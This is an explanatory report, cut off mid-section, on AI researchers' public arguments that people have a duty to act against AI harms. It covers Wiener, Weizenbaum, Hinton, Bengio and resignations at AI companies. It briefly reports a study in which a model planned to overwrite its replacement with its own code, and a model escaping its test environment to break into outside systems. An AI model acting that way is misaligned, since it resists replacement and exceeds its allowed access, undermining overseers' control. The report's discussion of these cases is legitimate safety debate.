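# AI researchers' public arguments that people have a duty to act against AI harms

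## What is an appeal to act against AI harms, and how did it begin?

An appeal to act against AI harms is a public statement that people ought to do something about a particular harm from artificial intelligence (AI). The harm can come from the systems themselves or from the companies, armies and officials that build and use them. Some harms are already happening. A standard example is face recognition software that makes more mistakes on dark-skinned women than on light-skinned men. Others may come later, and the gravest case is extinction risk, the chance that advanced AI causes the death of all or nearly all people.

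Many people make such appeals, but this report covers only those made by AI researchers, meaning people whose profession is to build AI systems or to study how the systems work and affect people. The definition includes people who audit others' software for bias as well as those who train the largest models, and it still includes researchers after they resign in protest. It excludes politicians, novelists and campaigners with no research background, although they often repeat what researchers have told them.

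An appeal to act against AI harms combines a warning with a claim about what the listener should do. "This program gives wrong answers about drug doses" is a warning, which anyone with access to the program can check. Adding "so your hospital should stop using it, and you should tell the director" makes it an appeal. Testing the program can't settle whether the appeal is right, because it is partly a claim about what the listener owes the patients. A warning can imply an appeal, as when a mechanic tells a driver that the car's brakes are gone, but an audience can also believe a warning and do nothing. Technology and Society's *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) opens with the question of why some warnings lead to concerted action while people ignore others.

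The distinction also limits what expertise can do. A toxicologist knows more than most people about what a compound does to the liver, but has no special knowledge of what strangers owe one another. Likewise, AI researchers' training supports their warnings about harm, but they need a moral argument, like anyone else, to show that people have a duty to act.

### The usual argument

Most appeals, once one fills in the parts that the speaker took for granted, run roughly like this:

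1. A serious harm is occurring, or is likely.
2. You now know of it.
3. You can do something about it.
4. You stand in some relation to it: you built the system, or you use it, or it may hurt you, or you are a citizen of a country that could govern it.
5. Therefore you ought to act.

Steps 1 to 4 describe the world and the listener, while step 5 is about what the listener ought to do. Connecting them takes a moral principle, something like "whoever knows of a serious harm, is connected to it and can do something about it ought to do so". Speakers hardly ever state this principle, and in everyday life they don't need to. Suppose you smell gas on the stairs of your apartment building. You know about a leak that could cause an explosion, you live there and you have a phone. You clearly ought to call the gas company, even if nobody states the principle.

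Each step is weaker with AI. Researchers disagree about how likely the worst harms are, and the listener usually knows of them second-hand. No single phone call brings out a crew to fix the problem, and a user or voter shares their connection to it with millions of others.

The appeal itself makes step 2 true. Someone who doesn't know that software in the local benefits office wrongly cuts off payments has an excuse for doing nothing, but loses it by reading the article. This gives people who would rather not have a duty a reason not to read it. Step 3 combines two claims, that a person can act and that acting would make a difference. Nearly anyone can sign a petition, but that doesn't settle whether one person's action would change the outcome or its probability, which philosophers call difference-making. Both claims are separate from the listener's efficacy belief, which is the belief that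 an action would work and that he or she can take it. People can hold this belief when it is false or lack it when it would be true.

Step 4 covers very different relations. An engineer who built part of a system may be complicit, meaning that they share responsibility for a harm by contributing to what others do. A bystander whom the same system may injure has contributed nothing, and their reason to act is closer to self-defense. One might doubt that the step is necessary, since a passer-by who sees a child drowning in a pond has a duty to help without any prior connection to the child or the pond. But the relation probably does affect how much a person has to do and who has to act first.

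A listener who accepts every step of this argument may still not know what "act" requires in the last one. Philosophers distinguish perfect from imperfect duties. A perfect duty requires a particular act. If you promised to drive your neighbor to the hospital at nine on Tuesday, you must do that, and a generous gift to the hospital is no substitute. An imperfect duty requires you to do your share but lets you choose how and when. The usual example is the duty to help people in need, which you can meet by giving money this year and time the next, but not by going through life helping nobody. Someone who ends an appeal with "so you must resign" is asserting a perfect duty, while someone who ends with "so do something" is asserting at most an imperfect one, which is much easier both to defend and to evade.

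The other difficulty is that almost nothing on the usual list of actions works if only one person does it. This is a collective action problem, a situation in which many people must act to get a result they all want, but each has little reason to act alone. Suppose cars fill the street outside a school every morning. All the parents would like the street to be quieter and safer, and it would be if most families walked. But a single family that starts walking barely reduces the traffic and now has to walk through it. The parents all mean well, but they lack a way to act together. Much of what AI researchers ask for, from open letters to treaties, is an attempt to provide one.

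### From Wiener to Weizenbaum

This kind of appeal is older than the field of AI. The term "artificial intelligence" came from a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Why the Computer Scientist Behind the World's First Chatbot Dedicated His Life*. In January 1947, the *Atlantic Monthly* had already printed a letter by Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Wiener founded cybernetics, a science of control and communication in animals and machines, which Triclot's *Norbert Wiener's politics and the history of cybernetics* describes as a by-product of the Second World War. Wiener's war work included a prototype of an automatic anti-aircraft gun, according to Technology and Society's *Speaking Out against Socially Destructive Technologies*.

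In *A Scientist Rebels*, Wiener (1947) refused to give a copy of a wartime paper to a research scientist who was working on guided missiles at an aircraft company. Wiener wrote that the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had made clear that providing scientific information "is not a necessarily innocent act". He argued that the scientists who built the atomic bomb had ended up putting unlimited power into the hands of the people they least trusted with it. Guided missiles, he wrote, could only kill foreign civilians indiscriminately, and anyone who wanted no part in that had to take responsibility for what he told to whom. This is an argument from complicity, in which the relation in step 4 above is that of a maker to the thing made.

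Wiener asked little of other people. The correspondent could apply for the paper to the government, which owned it. Wiener promised not to publish future work that might do damage in the hands of "irresponsible militarists", and he drew other scientists' attention to the letter so that they could make "their own independent decisions" if they faced the same situation. He gave no instructions to the general public, who could read the letter in a magazine.

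Wiener also conceded that the refusal was "pro forma", since the man could get the material elsewhere with enough effort. In *Pure Science*, an April 1947 column in the American Trotskyist paper *Labor Action*, Fenwick (1947) called the refusal honorable and "of limited utility", and added that people with lower moral standards and more consistent logic had attacked it successfully. So the objection that refusing makes no difference is about as old as the appeal itself. The objection works if the letter was meant to stop missiles, but not if the point was that Wiener should not help build them, because a person can decline to take part in something that will happen anyway.

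A year later, Wiener wrote about something closer to what people now call AI. In *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics*, an excerpt from the book *Cybernetics*, Wiener (1948) observed that a fast computing machine could serve as the central nervous system of an automatic factory, with instruments for senses and motors for muscles. He expected this to devalue routine mental work as earlier machines had devalued the human arm. He felt a duty to tell the people who would be harmed first, so he went to union officials. He suggested that fellow scientists make sure a large public understood where the work was heading, and that they confine their own efforts to fields far from war and exploitation.

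The next model was a statement on nuclear war signed by the philosopher Bertrand Russell and ten scientists. Russell had given a BBC radio talk on the subject, "Man's Peril", on December 23, 1954. According to McMaster University's *Remember your humanity, and forget the rest*, he thought an authoritative statement of scientific opinion would be a first step toward averting the danger. The statement appeared in London on July 9, 1955. Its signatories included the physicist Albert Einstein, who had died that April.

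In *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto*, Russell, Einstein and their co-signers (1955) called on scientists to assemble in a conference to appraise the danger. They also asked scientists and the general public to endorse a resolution urging governments to acknowledge publicly that a world war could not further their purposes, and to settle their disputes peacefully. Wiener had spoken as the maker of a weapon to other possible makers, whereas the signatories spoke "as human beings" and based their appeal on a danger that everyone faced.

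According to the Russell-Einstein Manifesto, no expert would say that the worst results of a nuclear war were certain, only that they were possible and that nobody could be sure of escaping them. The manifesto added that the people who knew most were the most gloomy. This is a claim about whom to believe, and AI researchers have since had reason both to make it about themselves and to dispute it. The manifesto also argued that people did nothing because "mankind" feels vague and abstract, and they could barely imagine that they and their own children might die.

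The manifesto's signatories recognized a severe collective action problem. An agreement to give up hydrogen bombs would collapse once war broke out, because a side that built them would beat a side that didn't. They therefore called for the renunciation of war itself and welcomed disarmament only as a first step. Proposals for an AI pause, a halt by agreement or law to the development of more capable models, now raise much the same worry. Scientists did meet, as the manifesto had asked, at what became the Pugwash Conferences. McMaster University's *I am gladly willing to sign your excellent statement* notes that the conferences won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995, though the prize isn't evidence that they kept anyone from starting a war.

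Joseph Weizenbaum was the first AI researcher to make a book-length case of this kind. In the 1960s, as a computer scientist at MIT, he had written ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning a user's statements into questions. His secretary knew that it understood nothing, but when he walked in on her using it, she behaved as if he had interrupted a private conversation. Her reaction disturbed him, but the historian Zachary Loeb, who has studied Weizenbaum's letters to the social critic Lewis Mumford, shows that he was worried about responsibility before then. At a symposium in 1965, Weizenbaum told computer professionals that they had to learn to say "I will not do this".

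Weizenbaum also had a personal reason. He was born in Germany to a Jewish family that fled the Nazis. In an interview passage in *Judging Computation*, he said that the conduct of German academics under Hitler weighed on him, and that he could not sit by and watch MIT behave in the same way.

In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum warned that people would hand over to computers decisions that call for wisdom and compassion, which he thought computers lack, and would then stop regarding those decisions as anyone's responsibility. He wrote for general readers as well as for the profession, but his request was mainly to people who worked with computers and those who taught them. He wanted them to ask whether a machine ought to do a task before asking whether it could, and to find the courage to say no. He especially criticized the belief that technology arrives whatever anybody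 does, which he called "a powerful tranquilizer of the conscience". His criticism defends step 3, because if a technology is inevitable, nobody can do anything about it and so nobody has a duty to.

John McCarthy, one of the organizers of the Dartmouth workshop, disliked the book. His more serious complaint was that moral preaching that is both vehement and vague invites abuse by whoever holds power. A demand for "courage" that doesn't list what to refuse is open to that criticism, though Weizenbaum did name some projects that he thought nobody should attempt, such as putting computers in roles that depend on respect, understanding and love between people. Loeb reports that other colleagues thanked Weizenbaum in private and told him they shared his concerns but had never voiced them in public. Weizenbaum found this both encouraging and sad. In April 1985, *Weizenbaum examines computers and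 society* (ben-Aaron, 1985) introduced him to MIT's students as an activist and the book as a best-seller.

The later episodes began in 2018, when Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published measurements of bias in commercial face analysis software and Google employees petitioned the company to leave a military AI project. In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause. That May, Geoffrey Hinton announced his departure from Google, and he and Yoshua Bengio signed a one-sentence statement on extinction risk. PauseAI UK's director told Foot (2026), in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*, that the group held its first protest in 2023, with two people. In June 2024 current and former employees of frontier AI companies, the firms that train the most capable models, published a letter demanding a right to warn the public. A call to prohibit superintelligence, AI better than the best humans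 at nearly every mental task, followed in October 2025. On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic, as Huamani reported in *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). PauseAI drew about 1,000 people to a rally on November 21, according to Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*. On December 5 hundreds marched through London in a protest that Murden (2026), in *Hundreds march against the machines in demonstration against Big Tech*, credits to the campaign group Pull The Plug.

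## Why do senior AI scientists say they must warn the public?

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio worked for decades on neural networks, programs that learn by adjusting the strengths of connections between many simple units, loosely as a brain does. Nearly all of today's prominent AI systems are neural networks. Hinton and Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, with Yann LeCun, who disagrees with them about how dangerous AI is. Hinton also won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics.

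Since 2023 both men have said that they have an obligation to warn people about AI, because they understand something that most people don't and because they helped to create the technology. They often give these reasons together, but they are separate arguments, and one can be wrong even if the other is right.

### How Bengio changed his mind

Bengio gave the fullest account in August 2023 in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, which he wrote to correct a BBC headline. According to the headline, he felt "lost" over his life's work, but he says he never told anyone that. He had told the BBC that the situation is emotionally challenging for people who have built a career and an identity around doing something useful.

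Bengio began his research in 1986. For most of the time since, he gave no thought to "dual use", the fact that people can use the same science for good or for harm, because his systems were far below human abilities and the work was academic. He now calls this "wrong and short-sighted". As AI moved into industry, he worked on biases that could lead to discrimination, and he started the discussions that led to the Montreal Declaration on responsible AI. But he neglected the possibility of losing control of machines smarter than people.

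Bengio neglected AI safety even after reviewing a draft of *Human Compatible*, a 2019 book by the computer scientist Stuart Russell about AI systems whose behavior departs from what people intended. He says he understood the argument intellectually but did not digest what it meant for his own career. He thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away and would probably look quite different from current systems, which made it hard to design safety mechanisms for it. So he kept trying to give neural networks the ability to reason deliberately, "somehow looking the other way".

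When ChatGPT came out, Bengio first looked for its failures, and he found some. Within a month or two he was more impressed by its command of language. GPT-4 reasoned better still, although he suspected that its makers had changed little except the amount of computing power, training and data. He had also spent more than two years on a method that might supply the reasoning these systems lacked, in which case the remaining gap to human-level AI was small. He lowered his estimate for human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence, and decided to sign the March 2023 pause letter. He then read more about AI safety and concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable.

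The argument for the danger was much the same as in 2019, but the danger was now expected sooner. The essay is therefore more persuasive about urgency than about whether AI would ever turn against people. For the latter, Bengio relies on Russell and other safety researchers.

Bengio's explanation for why able colleagues still disagree is mainly psychological. It is painful to think that your work may be contributing to something greatly destructive, so people who want to see themselves as good drift toward reassuring arguments. He admits that biases probably still affect his own thinking. He also compares the dispute to a familiar problem in machine learning, where several models fit the same data equally well but make very different predictions where there is little data. His remedy is to keep considering every view that is consistent with facts and logic, which rules out both being certain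 of doom and ridiculing other people's worries as science fiction.

The psychological explanation doesn't show who is right. It explains why AI researchers might resist a true warning, but people who have devoted their lives to a technology could just as easily overrate how powerful it will become. The comparison with thin data is better because it doesn't assume anyone is fooling themselves. But it also creates a problem for Bengio, because being a researcher can't settle the question if the evidence researchers share leaves it open.

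By April 2025, Bengio was describing his warning about AI as a responsibility. In *Transcript of The Catastrophic Risks of AI*, Bengio (2025) told a TED audience that his research had been "foundational" to AI as people know it. He said he wasn't sure how he felt about the nickname "godfather of AI", "but I do feel a responsibility to talk to you". He also pointed out that he is the most cited researcher in computer science, so one might expect the public to listen. But by his account, some 30,000 people signed the pause letter and nobody paused, and audiences tend to hear his concerns as one more apocalyptic prediction.

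### What Hinton regrets, and what he asks for

Hinton told Steven Bartlett, host of the podcast *The Diary of a CEO*, in June 2025 that he left Google mainly because of his age. He was 75, wanted to retire, and was making more mistakes when he programmed. According to the transcript in The Singju Post's *Godfather of AI* (2025), concern about AI affected only when he left, because he wanted to talk freely at a conference that MIT Technology Review was organizing. The press has often presented his departure as a matter of conscience. *'Godfather of AI' says AI is like a cute tiger cub* (Nolan, 2025) reports that he left in 2023 after becoming deeply concerned about the risks, and that he said at the time he wanted to speak openly.

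Google had encouraged Hinton to stay and work on safety in whatever way he liked, and he thought the company had behaved responsibly by holding back its early chatbots. But he said that at a big company "you kind of censor yourself". He felt it was wrong to say things that would damage Google while he worked there, even if he could have got away with it. His departure is therefore a poor example of a resignation in protest, and he doesn't present it as one. He told Bartlett that his advantage over worried people who still work in the industry is that he is old and unemployed. That gives him in particular a further reason to speak, because he has little to lose.

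When Bartlett asked how he felt about his life's work, Hinton said the danger "takes the edge off it" and made him sad. He said he didn't feel "particularly guilty" about developing AI 40 years ago, because nobody then had any idea it would happen this fast, and he hadn't gone ahead thinking it might wipe everyone out. He concluded, "So I feel I have a duty now to talk about the risks."

*Geoffrey Hinton, the godfather of AI* (Alpañés, 2026) reported that by October 2026 Hinton admitted to regretting his work to some extent. He had also stopped repeating a line from J. Robert Oppenheimer, one of the creators of the atomic bomb, that when you see something "technically sweet" you go ahead and do it. A person can regret how something turned out without believing that they did wrong. Nolan reports that Bengio does feel guilty for helping to invent deep learning, the use of neural networks with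 many layers. Bengio's complaint about the BBC is a reason for some caution with second-hand accounts of his feelings.

Hinton asks much less of the public than of himself. In the April 2025 interview that Nolan describes, Hinton said that the big companies were lobbying for even less regulation, and that "we have to have the public put pressure on governments". Two months later, Bartlett asked him what an ordinary worried person should do, and Hinton said not much. He compared the problem to climate change, which people won't solve by separating plastic bags from compostable ones, because the outcome depends on whether anyone can control the energy companies' lobbyists. According to The Singju Post's transcript, the one exception he made was pressing governments to force AI companies to work on safety. He thinks companies put too little into safety research because it earns them no profit.

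He also told Bartlett that he didn't believe anyone would slow AI down, because countries and companies are competing. In November 2026, Kennedy (2026), in *'Godfather' of artificial intelligence warns an AI 'Chernobyl' is coming*, placed him firmly among those who want to slow it down quickly. He may want a slowdown without expecting one, but the emphasis seems to have shifted.

### Does knowing how AI works create a duty to warn?

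The argument from knowledge is strong in simple cases. An inspector who finds a boiler leaking carbon monoxide has to tell the tenants, because they can't smell the gas and can leave once they know.

Part of what Hinton and Bengio say fits this pattern. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, a 2024 essay that followed many debates with LeCun and others, Bengio insists that nobody knows how to make an AI smarter than humans behave as its developers intend. He adds that people who tell him not to worry can't offer a satisfactory way to control even current systems. AI researchers are well placed to make such claims about the state of their field. They can also report experiments that the public would otherwise miss. In his TED talk, Bengio described a study in which researchers let a model read that a new version would replace it. The model's written reasoning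 then contained a plan to overwrite the new version with its own code.

Few outsiders would think of Hinton's main technical argument, which is that digital networks can share what they learn far faster than people can. Two copies of the same network can run on separate machines and study different parts of the internet. They can then average their connection strengths, so that each copy gains what the other has learned. Hinton told Bartlett that the copies can share trillions of bits of information per second this way, while two people talking manage perhaps 10. Human brains can't do this because each is wired differently, so one person's connection strengths would be useless to another. Hinton turned toward safety because of this idea and because a Google system called PaLM could explain why a joke was funny. The argument is a good reason to expect that machines which reach human level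 will go past it, but it isn't evidence either way about whether they would want to hurt anyone.

Technical knowledge of AI does not necessarily extend to its effects on society, and Hinton's work on neural networks gives him no special authority on job losses. His niece answers letters of complaint to a health service. A chatbot has cut the time she spends on each letter from 25 minutes to five, and Hinton concludes that the service needs a fifth as many people like her. His expertise helps him judge how much a chatbot can speed up the work. Whether managers then cut four jobs in five depends on how many complaints come in and what else the staff could be doing, which are questions for an economist. Hinton partly concedes this when he says in the same conversation that more efficient doctors would keep their jobs because people always want more health care. He still calls huge job losses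 "definitely more probable than not", and he may well be right.

Extinction risk depends on both how future systems behave and what companies and governments do with them. Bengio admitted in 2023 that AI researchers are used to running controlled experiments, but here have to reason in a way "closer to how many of our colleagues in the social sciences work". A year later, he discussed a December 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher gave extinction-level harm a 5% chance. He thought people could trust such figures to some extent, much as they trust economists' long-term predictions, though that isn't a very high standard.

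Hinton's own figure is even less firm. He usually says 10% to 20%, and calls it "just gut" or a "wild guess". The headline of Alpañés's interview quotes him as saying 1%, and a month later he told Kennedy that there was "a significant chance". Constantin (2026), in *'We're creating alien beings'*, reported that Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, has attacked Hinton's predictions as unscientific, and that Hinton replied by comparing AI to a bus that might crash.

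The experts also recognized the risk late. Hinton told Bartlett that other people had seen 20 years ago that AI might outgrow humanity, while he saw the risk as real only in the last few years. Half a century of work on neural networks had not helped him see it sooner. Bengio says that most AI researchers, himself included, had expected abilities like ChatGPT's to be decades away. Having underestimated AI once doesn't make someone a good forecaster, though it may give the public reason to worry more about another underestimate than about exaggeration.

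Yann LeCun disagrees with the scientists who warn the public, though he knows about as much about neural networks as they do. His friend Hinton summarizes LeCun's view as the belief that people will stay in control of AI systems because they build them and will make them obedient. Hinton finds this view extreme, and he says the same of Eliezer Yudkowsky's confidence that superintelligence would kill everyone. A member of the public can't choose between Turing Award winners by comparing their credentials. But when experts disagree about whether a technology is dangerous, the public has good reason to demand proper testing, even though it doesn't yet know that the technology is causing harm.

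Scientists' knowledge, then, supports a duty to report honestly, which includes saying which parts are guesswork and that equally qualified people disagree. Bengio's essays largely do this. He recounts that in 1939 the physicists Leo Szilard and Enrico Fermi were considering whether a nuclear chain reaction was possible. Fermi put the chance at about 10% and thought it was cautious to play it down, while Szilard thought it was more cautious to assume it would happen and take precautions. Bengio concludes that scientists shouldn't make claims they can't support, but decision-makers have to act before they are sure. A scientist who campaigns is both reporting evidence and arguing for action, and the audience needs to be able to tell which statements are which.

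### Does having helped to build AI create one?

People who helped make a problem have more reason than a stranger to help deal with it, so the argument from past contribution doesn't require the scientist to be wiser than anyone else. Hinton's defense is that he couldn't have foreseen this problem. If that's true, it is still an open question whether he has a duty to help.

Hinton says that he doesn't feel particularly guilty and, a few sentences later, that he has a duty. These statements are consistent because someone who couldn't have foreseen a harm isn't to blame for the original act, but still has a duty to respond to what they learn afterward. For example, if a company sells a heater that passes every test of its day, and ten years later its engineers discover that a part can catch fire, nobody should punish the company for having sold the heater, but it has to tell the owners. "We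 couldn't have known" would be a bad excuse for silence because the company now knows.

The comparison is imperfect because the company has a list of customers and can replace the part, whereas Hinton can't take back the ideas he spread, which many other people then developed. Talking publicly may be most of the repair he can make. It is also unclear from the argument how much repair is enough, or whether a few years of interviews would be.

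The claim that the harm was unforeseeable is also doubtful, since it depends on which harm and which year. Hinton says that some risks, such as autonomous weapons, "were always very obvious". Wiener and Weizenbaum had published their warnings about automation and about handing decisions to computers before Hinton's work in the 1980s. He could hardly have foreseen then how fast AI would advance, but that excuse gets weaker as the systems improve.

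Bengio's account is more self-critical than Hinton's. From about 2019 until ChatGPT appeared, he knew the argument, judged the danger remote and continued his work. If that judgment was reasonable on the evidence of the time, and most of his colleagues shared it, he is not much to blame. But he describes it as "looking the other way," which suggests he isn't comfortable with it. If he did look the other way, he has a stronger reason than Hinton to make amends.

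Senior scientists' past contributions to AI don't show that it is dangerous. If LeCun is right that people will stay in control, the pioneers have no catastrophe to prevent. If the warning is sound, their contributions are a reason only for that small group to step forward. The same reason doesn't apply to most of the people in Bengio's TED audience, who had never built an AI system.

### Warning together

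A scientist who warns alone can look like a crank, and colleagues who agree may say so only in private, as Weizenbaum's did. The Center for AI Safety published its *Statement on AI Risk* in May 2023 to address this problem. The statement is one sentence: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The organization explained that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that it wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts shared it. With common knowledge, everyone knows a thing and knows that the others know it too, so an expert who has seen the list of signatories no longer has to fear being the only one concerned.

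Hinton and Bengio head the list of signatories to the 2023 Statement on AI Risk. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed, which was possible because the statement is a single short sentence. It gives no probability, proposes no measures and doesn't say who should act, so people who plan to build superintelligence carefully can sign it alongside people who want to ban it. The statement usefully showed the public that many qualified people were worried, but it is a very weak appeal to act.

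In a much more specific letter on October 13, 2026, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Hinton and Bengio, called for an international body, according to Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026). They were responding to an incident that summer, when an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and to the disclosures of similar incidents that followed. The body would set containment standards for AI capable of cyberattacks, to keep models from reaching outside systems. It would also keep a registry of serious incidents and eventually publish it.

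Kervin (2026) reported in *Scientists want tighter controls after AI containment failures* that the signatories wanted independent oversight of such models and wanted developers to cut the models off from the internet by default. They asked developers to adopt strict containment at once, while governments worked on more formal measures. They didn't think voluntary promises were enough. A month earlier, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had made such promises in a White House accord with no formal means of enforcement.

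In *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* (Nichols, 2026), David Lie, a University of Toronto professor who signed the letter, said that "as scientists" they were concerned about models breaking containment during tests. He said they had drafted the letter after talking to people in both AI and computer security. The argument from knowledge is strong here because the incidents had already happened and preventing more is partly a technical matter.

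Their expertise is less useful for judging whether an international body would work, or whether governments would create one. Scientists had already called in September 2024 for national authorities to respond to AI incidents and, in the long term, for an international body, as Fortune (2024) reported. In September 2026, more than 100 experts signed a letter calling for independent oversight of the leading AI companies, according to *Canadian experts back call for independent watchdogs* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026). Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, had suggested an international "technology stability board" that would include incident reporting, but the European Union's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, told Reuters that the EU's AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI.

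LeCun didn't sign the letter. Reuters reports that he has argued the recent incidents mainly reflect engineering failures rather than existential risks. This is a reasonable answer to warnings of extinction, since a model that gets out of a badly secured test is evidence about the test's security and much weaker evidence about what a superintelligence would do. But the letter's requests don't depend on extinction. Containment standards are meant to prevent badly secured tests, and a person can believe that AI will never threaten humanity and still want a public record of its break-ins. LeCun's argument is stronger against the proposed regulator, because companies might manage the problem themselves if ordinary good engineering would fix it. Whether they would do so without being forced is a question about how companies behave, which nobody can answer from knowing how neural networks learn.

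## Must people who work at AI companies speak out or quit?

Hinton and Bengio's two reasons for speaking out apply more strongly to the people who train models at companies like OpenAI or Anthropic today. These employees are still contributing and can stop, whereas Hinton and Bengio can't take back work they did decades ago. Employees also see how their companies behave, which outsiders mostly have to guess. Besides deciding whether to speak out, they have to ask whether they should leave.

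### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced in posts on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years on pretraining, the stage in which an AI model learns from vast quantities of data. According to the news agency AFP, he did this work first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, which he had considered more cautious. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. He said both were racing toward AI that improves itself and "gambling with our lives".

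His complaints about the two companies differed. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) quotes him as saying that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". Anthropic's staff did understand the stakes, he wrote, but they were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed nobody else would act responsibly. He added that executives who sound sensible in the press express fear in private. In a later post, quoted in *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), he wrote that the remedy might include "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities".

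Coxon urged other researchers to think about what the next few years would feel like. According to Fortune (2026), he asked whether they wanted to start training a superintelligence "without a rigorous understanding of its mind". He then asked whether they should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or "take this moment to call for different conditions". Nolan describes this as a call for other employees to follow his lead. Taken literally, Coxon's words are milder, since a researcher can call for different conditions and keep the job. He is appealing to an imperfect duty, because he leaves each colleague to decide what to do.

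The posts drew more than 100 million views within about a day, and some of Coxon's former colleagues publicly agreed with him. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend), wrote that "Jacob is correct here" and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He believed that Anthropic was trying its best. But The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* reported that he also said the company had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. According to AFP, he considered the risk from current models low.

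Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, posted in a personal capacity that more senior employees tend to be more worried. He wrote that developers carry on anyway because of commercial incentives and the belief that they are racing against less responsible companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", as paddo reports. But in an essay published the day before, Amodei had written that pacing AI "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

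These people hold similar beliefs about the danger, yet Coxon left and the others stayed. They disagree about what someone with those beliefs should do.

Coxon did not report any hidden misconduct. He told Axios' *Scoop* that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He was worried about the future, because a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners" or skip steps in its oversight. The headline called him a whistleblower, but that word usually means someone with a specific fact to report, such as a nurse who finds that a colleague is falsifying patients' records. Coxon was objecting to the whole enterprise, so his case for leaving depends on whether the race is justified, which outsiders can also argue about.

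### Earlier departures

Jan Leike, who co-led the OpenAI team responsible for controlling future superintelligent systems, resigned in May 2024, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He asked his former colleagues to act with a seriousness that fit what they were building and told them that the world was counting on them, but he didn't ask them to quit. Within weeks he joined Anthropic, which also develops advanced AI.

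The "Right to Warn" letter followed in June 2024. Eleven of its thirteen signers were current or former OpenAI employees, and the other two had worked at Google DeepMind. They called on AI companies to end agreements that forbid criticism about risks, provide an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and independent experts, support a culture open to criticism, and protect people who go public after other channels have failed. OpenAI had asked departing staff to promise never to disparage it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the signers, had refused when he left, although he expected this to cost him most of his family's wealth. OpenAI then withdrew the threat.

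Suchir Balaji expected more of others than any of them did. He had helped to collect training data at OpenAI and had concluded that the company's use of copyrighted work was illegal and harmed the people who produced it. He left in August 2024. That October, about a month before his death, he told The New York Times, "If you believe what I believe, you have to just leave the company." He was asserting a perfect duty, though only for people who share his beliefs. He also thought the harm was already happening, so his argument for quitting doesn't depend on a forecast of extinction.

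Two more people resigned in February 2026. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safety team at Anthropic, wrote that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", according to The Deep Dive's *Anthropic Safety Head Abandons Tech for Poetry, Warns of Global Crises*. He included himself in this criticism but didn't suggest anything specific for his colleagues to do. PC Gamer reported that his letter had footnotes and ended with a poem. He planned to study poetry.

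Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned over the company's plan to put advertisements in ChatGPT. She feared that the company would come to exploit what people confide to the chatbot. Hitzig proposed that business customers pay for other people's free access, or that an independent body oversee the advertising and the users' data. Her proposals were easier to act on than Sharma's, because a company can accept or reject them.

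### The case for leaving

According to the argument from complicity, which Wiener made about guided missiles, an employee who believes that a project is wrong has a reason to stop working on it, even if it will go ahead without them. The strength of the argument depends on what the employee does and knows. Coxon knew that his job was to make models more capable, which he thought was dangerous. An accountant at the same company contributes less directly. A safety researcher may be reducing the harm, so the argument applies to them only if their work also helps the company do something it shouldn't.

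Safety research at an AI company might contribute to harm, because safety researchers make a model easier to sell and their presence reassures the public. Their position is like that of a fire inspector who works for a fireworks factory in the middle of a town. The inspector prevents fires, which makes everybody safer as long as the factory is there. But if the town council would have closed the factory without the inspector's reports, the inspector is helping to keep the town in danger.

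People also leave so that they can speak. Hinton said that employees of a big company censor themselves, and Coxon's remark about frightened executives suggests that some do. But Hubinger and Marks said very damaging things about their own industry and kept their jobs, at least at the time, so people don't always have to quit to speak out. OpenAI's old exit agreements show that quitting doesn't always free them to speak, either. How much freedom a person gains by leaving depends on the employer and on what they signed.

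Quitting can also make a warning more believable, because the person gives something up. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), critics say that Anthropic and OpenAI exaggerate the danger to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that would favor them over smaller rivals. A researcher who holds shares and talks about doom is open to this suspicion. Coxon left after four months, two months before his first Anthropic shares would have become his to keep. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Axios. Nolan reports that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, so he may have given up a lot of money.

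He still owns shares in OpenAI, though, so Fortune's commentary went too far in suggesting that nobody could accuse him of standing to make millions. A sacrifice is evidence only of sincerity, since people have given up fortunes for mistaken beliefs. Hubinger's reply is persuasive because he admitted something embarrassing about his own employer shortly before it planned to sell shares. On whether Anthropic has a plan, his word is probably worth more than Coxon's, because his job is to find one.

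### The case for staying

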